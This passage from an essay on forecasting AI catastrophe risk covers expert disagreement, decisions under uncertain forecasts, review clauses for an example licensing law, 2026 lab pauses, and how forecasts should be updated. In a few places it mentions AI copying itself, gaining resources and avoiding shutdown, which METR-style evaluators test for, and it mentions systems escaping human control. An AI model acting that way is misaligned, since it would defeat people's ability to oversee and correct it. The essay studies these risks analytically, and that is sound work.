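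Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The sign that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

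A sceptic's low starting estimate limits how much they can expect to raise it. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a related point about disagreements in general, which is that if one question were likely to settle a large dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

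An expected change of 5% doesn't rule out a large change. The median sceptic gave the METR finding only a 1% chance but would raise their risk estimate tenfold if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. If the concerned group is right about how likely such findings are, the sceptics may have to change their estimates more than they expect. Even after the METR finding, the sceptics' median risk estimate would be 1% and the concerned group's about 25%.

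### The strongest signs for each side

This table gives each group's median answers for some of the events due by 2030. Because they are medians, the two risks in a cell don't always average out to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
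| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group makes the finding described above | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| The US requires tests before companies deploy AI | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative event was people like themselves changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would assume their peers had learned something important. That is sensible, but such a sign is of limited use to a legislator because it doesn't identify the evidence that persuaded them, and she would do better to look at that evidence. It would also be a poor sign to write into a law, because people may change their stated estimates if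 they know those estimates will decide a policy.

The other strong signs differed between the groups. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know whether the alignment problem was being solved, while the sceptics were more interested in technologies that could kill everyone and in AI systems that had sought power. Most people in both groups found at least one question quite informative. The median participant's best question scored 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics, but these were often different questions.

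Six questions were uninformative to the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Some participants thought growth had no bearing on the risk. Another thought fast growth could mean either that AI was aligned well enough to be useful or that it was becoming dangerously capable. A sign that supports both scenarios equally doesn't help tell them apart either.

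The required tests in the last row of the table may have the same problem as the emergency halt. They might reduce the risk, but a government might also order them because AI had become alarming. Participants mostly took into account what a policy would imply about the state of AI, so the researchers warn against reading the answers as judgements of whether a policy works. The concerned group would lower its estimate to 17% if the US and China both joined a well-funded international body for AI safety, compared with 22% if they didn't. Joining such a body is the closest thing in the study to the verification agreement. The difference suggests that concerned people would find such an agreement reassuring, but it doesn't imply that signing one would cut the risk by five points.

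People can also disagree about whether a sign makes an outcome more or less likely. In a quick forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17%, lower than the median if no such events occurred. Perhaps more thought led some to expect that governments would respond. The groups were small and the two versions may have differed, so the gap between 37% and 17% could also be noise. Still, anyone who plans to treat a disaster as evidence for or against a law should decide beforehand which it would be.

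Even the METR question, one of the best in the study, has an unclear definition. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI system counts as avoiding shutdown if it rents space from several cloud companies and replaces any copy that somebody deletes, or whether it has to break into secure private computers, which is much harder. Two people who had agreed to be guided by the result could still disagree in 2030 about whether it had happened.

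### Early evidence in a policy dispute

The licensing law shows why a good sign can change one person's mind but leave a dispute largely unchanged. Suppose an opponent gives the law a 10% chance of binding and a supporter gives it 90%. Suppose also that both accept the forecaster's 70% and 20% for the verification agreement and her risk estimates for each scenario.

| | Risk with the law, now | After an agreement | After no agreement |
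|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 20.2% | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| Undecided forecaster | 13.0% | 8.0% | 17.1% |
| Supporter | 5.8% | 4.6% | 8.1% |

The risk without the law is still 12%. The undecided forecaster will favour or oppose the law depending on the news, but the opponent will think it harmful and the supporter beneficial either way. Learning the news narrows the gap between those two from 14.4 points to about 12 or 13.

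If a second sign were as informative as the first and both were favourable, the opponent's credence that the law binds would rise to 58% and his estimate of the risk would fall to just below 12%. But this holds only if the signs are independent within each scenario. The inspectors' first visit under the agreement, for example, would add very little as a second sign, because a visit was likely once the governments had signed. The participants in the adversarial collaboration weren't asked how their signs were related, so nobody knows how much a series of surprises would have changed their estimates.

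The opponent might also reject the 70% and 20%. If he thinks the rival would sign in either case and then cheat, he won't count an agreement as evidence. Advisers who want to use early signs in a dispute should therefore get both sides to write down these two probabilities before the news arrives. If the sides can't agree on them, they have at least learned that they disagree about the rival's motives, and they can start investigating those motives now.

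Much of the dispute over catastrophe concerns events too far off to be tested by any sign due by 2030. Both the concerned participants and the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

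The two sides may be able to agree on a policy without agreeing about the risk. One sceptic thought the response should be the same for a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as for a 25% chance, since both are far too high. That reasoning works for measures that almost certainly reduce the risk, but it doesn't help with the licensing law, because the supporter and the opponent disagree about whether the law makes things better or worse. For them, signs of how the rival and the companies respond are likely to be more useful than signs of how dangerous AI is.

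## Deciding when the forecast is widely spread

The licensing forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 13% with the law and 12% without it, so the averages narrowly favour voting no. But her 13% is the average of two equally likely cases, one with a 4% risk and one with a 22% risk. One legislator may reject the law because it could nearly double the risk, while another may support it as the only chance of getting the risk down to 4%. Whether either argument is sound depends on what counts as success and on whether the legislature can reverse its decision later.

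### One vote, with only catastrophe at stake

The spread of the forecast makes no difference if the legislature votes once, can never revisit the law, and cares only about whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose drawing a red ball stands for a catastrophe. Tossing a coin to choose between an urn with 4 red balls out of 100 and one with 22, then drawing a ball, is exactly as dangerous as drawing from an urn with 13.

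Many people would pay to draw from the urn with 13 because they dislike not knowing the odds. That preference is understandable, but acting on it wouldn't prevent any catastrophes. The legislator who hopes for 4% makes a different mistake, which is to treat a low risk as the goal. The law gives her an even chance of reaching that goal, but it also makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, and a catastrophe is what she wants to avoid.

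Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule for such choices is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A legislator who counts the catastrophe here as existential votes no, because that raises the chance of an acceptable outcome from 87% to 88%. The rule also gives her a reason to keep looking after she has found a fairly safe option, since one more percentage point of safety is worth more than almost any gain in convenience. Like any rule based only on the chance of success, it fails if middling futures are likely.

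The restriction to a single choice matters because the spread affects the total risk when a risk is repeated. If the risk of catastrophe is known to be 13% in each of three decades, the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is 34%. If the risk is either 4% in every decade or 22% in every decade, with each equally likely, the chance is 32%. The spread slightly lowers the total because the world can end only once, and at 22% a later decade's risk is more likely to come after the world has already ended.

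### Gambling to clear a bar

Spread matters more when the forecast is about something that varies by degree and success means reaching a threshold. An example is how good safety methods will be when somebody builds superintelligence. Similarly, a football team that is a goal down in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward. This makes the team more likely both to score and to concede, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

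Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. The chance of success depends only on how many standard deviations separate the middle of the curve from the bar:

P(success) = P(Z > (bar − mean) / standard deviation)

Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Doubling the spread halves the distance to the bar, measured in standard deviations.

| Middle of the forecast | Success with the original spread | Success with double the spread |
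|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the bar | 16% | 31% |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% |
| One standard deviation above the bar | 84% | 69% |

A pessimist who expects to fall short should therefore accept a gamble that an optimist should refuse, even if they fully agree about its effects. This could explain some bitter arguments about AI policy in which each side assumes the other has misunderstood the proposal.

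People have argued similarly about who should control AI companies. A company under one person's control may be unusually careful or unusually reckless, whereas boards and committees tend to settle on similar policies. Someone who expects those policies to end in disaster might prefer individual control because it gives some chance of a better outcome. One reply is that a reckless company can push the whole field forward by releasing a powerful model, but a careful one can't make its competitors pause. If so, individual control lowers the middle of the forecast as well as widening it.

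The spread in the forecast doesn't lower the bar for the licensing law. The forecaster's 4% and 22% are already the chances of catastrophe in each scenario, so a legislator who gave the law extra weight because of the spread would count the spread twice.

### Why pessimists should hesitate

A pessimist's case for gambling depends on her pessimism being correct. Suppose a drastic act would double the spread of the forecast but also move its middle half a standard deviation in the wrong direction. If the pessimist is right, the act raises the chance of success from 16% to 23%. If the optimist is right, it cuts the chance from 84% to 60%. Someone unsure which of them is right should act only if she is at least 78% confident that the pessimist is. People who overestimate doom will take many gambles that fail this test.

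Yudkowsky thinks humanity will very probably fail, but he argued against most long shots in his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity". Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises the essay as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival by aiming at "dying with dignity". Yudkowsky also warned that people who think a drastic act would slightly improve the odds are usually wrong, and often wrong about whether it helps at all.

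In a passage that appears in Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of extinction. On this scale, doubling a one-in-a-million chance of survival counts about as much as doubling a 1% chance. That gives people who expect to lose a reason to keep making small improvements, and it may be good for morale.

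Maximising the average log odds would be a bad rule for choosing between gambles. Suppose the chance of survival is 10%, and a gamble would make it 2% or 20% with equal probability. The gamble raises the overall chance to 11%, but it lowers the average log odds to the level of a certain 6.7% chance, so someone following the rule would refuse it. If she took the gamble anyway, she would have a reason not to find out whether the true figure was 2% or 20%, since finding out would on average lower her log odds. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should compare the probabilities instead.

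Ladish finds "dying with dignity" depressing and prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games. A losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game, and she should play as though one of them is coming. In the LessWrong discussion *Okay, but isn’t “playing to your outs” encouraging people to do crazy or violent things?*, a critic thought a vague instruction not to do crazy or violent things wasn't much reassurance. Ladish replied that people failing to come up with good plans was a bigger part of the problem than people coming up with dangerous ones.

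He may be right about the people he knows, but the critic's worry seems sound. A card player knows how many outs, or winning cards, are left in the deck, and if she plays badly she only loses a game she was already losing. Someone with a plan to save the world has usually guessed how many ways of saving it are left, and the plan may also ruin other people's chances of doing so.

Gambling early can therefore be worse than it seems. Suppose the pessimist's gamble, which could raise the chance of success from 16% to 31%, would also wreck any hope of international cooperation. If she waits, there is a 25% chance that a treaty becomes possible and raises the chance of success to 80%. Waiting gives her a 32% chance overall (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 16%), slightly better than the gamble. She would miss this if she compared the gamble only with the 16% chance she has if nothing changes.

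Others may also be considering the same drastic act. Suppose five groups could each carry it out alone, and it would do harm. Each group judges the effect honestly but has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding that the act would help. If their errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one group goes ahead, and everyone bears the result. Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

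If the five groups agreed to act only when at least three were in favour, the chance of the harmful act would fall to about 3%. Groups that read the same essays will tend to make the same mistakes, so a real vote would reduce the risk by less. The curse can also block good acts. If a helpful treaty needs all five signatures, one group's misjudgement is enough to stop it.

Gamblers who can bet repeatedly have another reason for restraint. A gambler with a 60% chance of doubling each stake, and a 40% chance of losing it, who bets all her money ten times will end with about six times her original money on average, but has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing repeated bets, she would stake 20% of her money each time. A legislature can't stake a fraction of humanity's survival, but it can often divide a large decision into smaller ones and look at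 the result of each.

### A law with a review clause

Suppose the licensing law requires the legislature to review it after a year and repeal it if the government hasn't signed a verification agreement with its main rival. The forecaster estimates a 45% chance of an agreement and an 8% risk if one is signed. Without an agreement, the legislature repeals the law and the risk goes back to 12%.

Risk with the review clause = 0.45 × 8% + 0.55 × 12% = 10.2%

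The same law would raise the risk to 13% if it were permanent, so the clause turns a slightly harmful law into a useful one. With the option to repeal, the law lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points compared with having no law. If the legislature could learn for certain whether the law binds worldwide or displaces development, the risk would be 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 12% = 8%, so the agreement provides a little under half the benefit of perfect information.

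The option is valuable because the spread is wide. If the two scenarios had risks of 10% and 16%, their average would still be 13%, but the review clause would only bring the risk to 11.7%. The forecaster's colleague, who expects 13% whatever happens, would gain nothing from a review, because nothing he learned would make him want to keep the law.

The 10.2% assumes that repeal returns the risk to its original 12%, that the trial year adds no risk, and that the legislature actually repeals the law.

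| Situation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Permanent law | 13.0% |
| No law | 12.0% |
| Review clause, all assumptions hold | 10.2% |
| Repeal only brings the risk back to 14% | 11.3% |
| The trial year adds one point of risk | 11.2% |
| Without an agreement, the legislature repeals the law only half the time | 11.6% |
| Repeal happens three-quarters of the time and brings the risk back to 14%, and the year adds half a point | 12.2% |

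No single failure in the table removes the whole benefit, but the modest failures in the last row remove it when combined, and they are quite likely to occur together. Companies that have built data centres abroad may not move them back when the law ends, and the officials who issue licences will have a year to find reasons to keep issuing them. If the risk stayed above about 15.3% after repeal, that alone would make the reviewed law worse than no law.

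Legislatures are slow to repeal laws, so the drafter might prefer a sunset clause, under which the law lapses unless the legislature renews it. This makes it easier to drop a failed law, but a successful one could also lapse. If the legislature renewed the law only half the time after an agreement, and always let it lapse otherwise, the risk would be 11.1%.

The clause could also change how governments and companies respond to the law. A rival government might not match rules that may disappear in a year. If the chance that the law binds worldwide fell from 50% to 40%, the risk would be about 11%, and if it fell below 26%, the law would no longer be worth trying. But companies might also be less willing to move abroad to escape a law that could soon end. The forecaster should therefore give separate estimates for the permanent law and the one with the clause.

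Waiting a year before voting wouldn't achieve the same thing here, because the legislature needs to see how the rival reacts to the law. Waiting makes more sense when useful evidence will arrive anyway and acting now would be hard to undo.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's limits

Anthropic applied the second kind of reasoning on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive announced that it would postpone training its next model. Amodei (2026) thinks the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, people can use extra time to reduce the risk as well as to learn how large it is.

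Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the main purposes were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over 100 more.

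It makes sense to improve security before a model exists, because a company can delete its own model but not a stolen copy. Anthropic has also held back models at later stages. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and that it limited its own staff's use of one model. Those steps are easy to reverse, but they come after the model has become worth stealing.

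Like the review clause, the delay has a date and a condition, and it depends on similar assumptions. Anthropic can start training in January, but it can't recover the six weeks if its competitors use them. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months. The actual loss is probably somewhat less, because smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors apparently weren't alarmed, though one day's trading in a company listed for less than two weeks is weak evidence.

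Asking whether a less careful company gains ground is the equivalent of asking whether the trial year adds risk. Amodei takes that danger seriously. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

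The condition is the weak point because only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied with its own progress, whereas anyone can check whether two governments have signed an agreement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would discover that it couldn't and then stop. Outside evaluators now work inside the company and might provide a check, but Zvi says the labs haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised. Outsiders could therefore learn little from a restart in January about whether the model had become safer to train.

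Anthropic is also adopting a shorter wait. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He proposes that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

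The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 is more accurate, and that the driver should stop. He supposes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would take 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would take about 12 to 18 months.

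The fog in Häggström's analogy matters more to the argument than the speeds. Slowing down has option value only if the driver can see the edge in time to brake, and Häggström thinks she can't. Amodei hopes to use the extra time to improve visibility. In September he had made this a condition, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must use the time it gains wisely. A two-week wait seems too short to learn much about a new model, but trying one could still show whether such a wait is workable.

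OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman wants limits because systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control.

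This argument rests on reversibility, because a government or company can raise a limit that proves too strict but may be unable to restore one once a system has escaped control. The scheme also resembles a sunset clause, because progress stops unless developers produce evidence that they can continue safely. A limit that is too low delays benefits and may give a lead to somebody who ignores it. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards.

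OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. This implies that no amount of wealth or medicine would make up for losing control. A company that cared only about keeping humanity in control, and whose choice didn't affect what others built, would do best never to build superintelligence. OpenAI's decision to continue therefore has to rest on the benefits, or on a belief that others would build it less safely.

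The main measure OpenAI is considering for the thresholds is perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. UA.News also notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Two companies could therefore accept the same limit and still disagree about whether one had crossed it, with nobody to settle the dispute.

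## Revising the forecast as news arrives

The licensing forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 13% today. She gives a 45% chance to a verification agreement, which would take her to 8%, and without one she would say 17.1%. These later estimates average out to the one she holds now:

0.45 × 8% + 0.55 × 17.1% = 13%

A forecaster's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Every future either contains an agreement or doesn't, so the catastrophes in the two groups must add up to the total.

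A good forecaster can still sometimes predict which way she will probably move. The licensing forecaster will probably become more worried, because she thinks an agreement is slightly less likely than not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more extreme case in an essay on how people revise their views of AI risk. Someone who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election opens a newspaper that will settle it. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1% chance of falling by 99, so the expected change is zero.

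### How far a low estimate can rise

The averaging rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 1% and gives a chance c to ever reaching 10%. In the futures where she gets there, her estimate is at least 10% at that moment. In the others it can't be below zero. So:

1% ≥ c × 10% + (1 − c) × 0%

So c is at most 10%. In general, as Carlsmith puts it, nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their credence will grow x-fold.

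The limit is stricter for someone who doesn't expect her estimate to fall to zero. The licensing forecaster's estimate is 13%. If it could fall to zero, she could give at most a 59% chance that it will ever reach 22%. But she doesn't expect it to fall below 4%, which lowers the limit to 50%, the same chance she gives to displaced development.

The limit is severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Thorstad also doubts that estimating AI risk makes sense at all, and Carlsmith suspects that this is their bigger disagreement.

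More commonly, sceptics keep their probability of doom below one in a thousand until the argument for doom appears in a leading scientific journal. If there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and it would take a sceptic above 1%, she should already be above one in a thousand. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

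### Feelings that arrive late

Carlsmith wrote soon after GPT-4's release, which had alarmed many people who weren't worried before. Some had good reason to become worried, because they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly. Carlsmith had expected it, but the newest models still shocked him.

His explanation is that people can believe something without it feeling real. A recruit may say that the trenches will be horrible and that some of his friends will die, and still be unprepared when it happens. If people ignore this gap when they forecast, their estimates will jump when they get news they had already predicted.

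Suppose someone in 2023 is 80% sure that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She guesses a 20% chance of doom if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. GPT-6 arrives and is as smart as she expected, but she gets scared and raises her estimate to 50%. She has learned only that her 80% prediction came true, which justifies a rise from 18% to 20%. If 50% is the right estimate given that evidence, she should have said 42% from the start (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%).

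Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that somebody would build the relevant kind of AI by then. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if somebody does build it. He realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when facing such machines, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

This reasoning only works if the later fear deserves trust. Someone with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because his future self will have seen more, and he would trust him equally if he were less afraid. A forecaster who is unsure whether to do the same could ask herself what GPT-6 would have to do to frighten her. If she can name an ability, she can forecast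 it now, but if she can only name the feeling, her fear is probably closer to the phobia.

One reader objected that nobody has a well-defined set of probabilities for their own future beliefs, and Carlsmith largely accepts this. Someone pressed for the chance that the next president is a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then one in 10⁴⁰, a ten-billion-fold rise, without having reasoned badly about anything that matters. Carlsmith also warns against holding a new estimate down to stay consistent with an old one. If the old number was wrong, he thinks it is best to say "oops" and change it.

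### When worry should rise steadily

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe. Someone who thinks doom is unlikely should expect to worry less as the years pass, so if she keeps getting more worried, her first estimate of the risk may have been too low.

There are exceptions, and he credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with a good example. A passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile down the river will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her current risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will reach the one-mile point, see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%, even though she will probably survive.

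Views on AI can have the same structure. Someone may think AGI will probably arrive by 2070, that it carries a small risk of doom, and that nobody will learn much in advance about whether it is safe. She should expect to become more worried as AGI approaches and to relax only after it arrives. If she instead thinks the risk is 1% a year until 2050 and zero after that, each safe year should make her a little less worried.

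The licensing forecaster's estimate will also probably rise steadily. Suppose an agreement, if it comes, is equally likely to come at any point in the year.

| Months without an agreement | Chance that the law binds worldwide | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13.0% |
| 3 | 46% | 13.6% |
| 6 | 42% | 14.5% |
| 9 | 36% | 15.5% |
| 12 | 27% | 17.1% |

She sees a 55% chance that she will go through the whole table and become more worried at every step, which would not be a mistake. If the governments sign at any point, her estimate drops to 8%.

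We can learn more from the size of an increase than from its direction. The missing sign justifies raising the estimate from 8% to 10%. A passenger who raises hers to 50% must have some other reason, such as the sound of a waterfall, or her first estimate was wrong.

### Swings and the movement test

Repeated swings are harder to justify. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems suspiciously specific. He thinks such swings can be consistent with the averaging rule.

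A reader replied with a calculation of how unlikely regular swings should be. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 20% should give herself at most a 2/3 chance of reaching 30%. Once at 30%, she should give herself at most a 7/8 chance of falling back to 20%, because her credence in survival would have to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of going up and back down ten times is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about half a percent. Someone who expects her estimate to swing back and forth every week for the rest of the year therefore isn't describing responses to evidence.

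Grace suggested the more sympathetic explanation that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, neither day's number is the person's considered view, and it would be better to report something like the average of the two.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out a test that applies to swings of any size. It compares two quantities:

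- Movement: the sum of the squared changes in a credence.
- Uncertainty: p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

If a forecaster follows the averaging rule, the movement she expects equals the fall in uncertainty she expects. Write p for her credence today, q for her later credence and E for the average over what might happen. Since E[q] = p:

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]

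Here is the calculation for the licensing forecaster's credence that the law binds worldwide, which starts at 50% with an uncertainty of 0.25.

| News | Chance | New credence | Squared change | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 45% | 78% | 0.077 | 0.173 |
| No agreement | 55% | 27% | 0.052 | 0.198 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.063 | 0.187 |

The expected movement is 0.063, and uncertainty falls on average by 0.25 − 0.187 = 0.063.

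Suppose a person moves from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each of her 20 moves adds 0.01 (0.1 squared), so her total movement is 0.20, and she ends as uncertain as she began. Starting from 20%, she should have expected a total of only 0.16 even if she were going to learn the answer for certain. Excess movement suggests that a person overreacts to news, counts the same news twice, or reports her mood. Too little movement suggests that she reacts too slowly. Someone who goes from 50% to certainty in one-point steps has a total movement of only 0.005, while her uncertainty has fallen by 0.25.

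The test doesn't require anyone to know whether the catastrophe happened, so it is unusually useful for forecasts of extinction. But movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal only on average, so one person's record is weak evidence. Suppose a careful forecaster at 10% has a one-in-three chance of receiving news that raises her forecast to 30%, and will otherwise lower it to zero. If the bad news comes, her movement is 0.04 while her uncertainty rises by 0.12. She would appear to have overreacted even though she updated correctly.

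Pooling the records of a hundred AI researchers would help less than it seems, because they all read about the same models and incidents. Testing one researcher on many unrelated questions would be better. Each question also has to stay the same, since an unannounced change to the deadline can move an estimate a long way.

### A panel that answered twice

Large groups rarely answer the same long-range question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an exception from the eighth wave of the LEAP panel. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

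| | 2025 average | 2026 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts. In 2025, they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, and by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century".

The averaging rule applies to an expected level as well as to a probability, so the panel shouldn't have expected its average to rise. Either AI advanced more than the panellists had expected over those nine months, or their initial forecasts were too low. One rise isn't enough to tell which, because the panellists were all reacting to the same few developments. Several more rises in a row would suggest that they keep underestimating AI.

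Individual answers moved much more than the averages. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a full level. Some may have interpreted the same news in opposite ways, but these large moves probably also include a good deal of noise, since few people remember how they spread their probabilities nine months earlier. The institute could measure the noise by asking some panellists the question again after a week.

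Experts who answered Wave 8 in April needed to raise another of their forecasts before the survey had closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take humans up to 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The year's record can't fall unless that figure is corrected, so a forecast of 3.4 hours now implied very little progress in the remaining seven months.

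### A change of method

Liam Robins is unusual in having published his reasoning twice. In June 2025, he put his p(doom) at about 3%. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), published in August 2026, explains the more than fivefold increase.

In both years, he started from eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", any one of which would avert doom if true. He multiplied together the chances that each is false. This gave 37.5% in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026. He then adjusted the result for what other people think. In 2025 the adjustment cut his estimate by a factor of 11, partly because insiders at AI companies and in government seemed unworried. In 2026 he dropped that consideration and gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters, whose median for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%:

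0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If he had kept the 2025 adjustment, his new estimate would have been about 3.8%. His revised views on the eleven claims therefore account for less than half a point of the 14-point rise, and the change of method accounts for the rest. He says much the same and calls the earlier adjustment a mistake.

That is a respectable way to revise, close to Carlsmith's "oops". But news and method are harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests, because one reason Robins stopped deferring to insiders was that many of them had started issuing warnings. The result is also much less precise than its two decimal places imply. Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary, and using 80% would have given 9.1%.

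There is even some doubt about his starting estimate. The 2026 post gives his earlier figure as 3.38%, but the earlier post is titled *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). The difference is trivial next to 17%, but it shows how easily a person can lose track of an old estimate, even a published one.

### The revisions of November 2026

Many people changed their forecasts at the same time after METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

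The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included.

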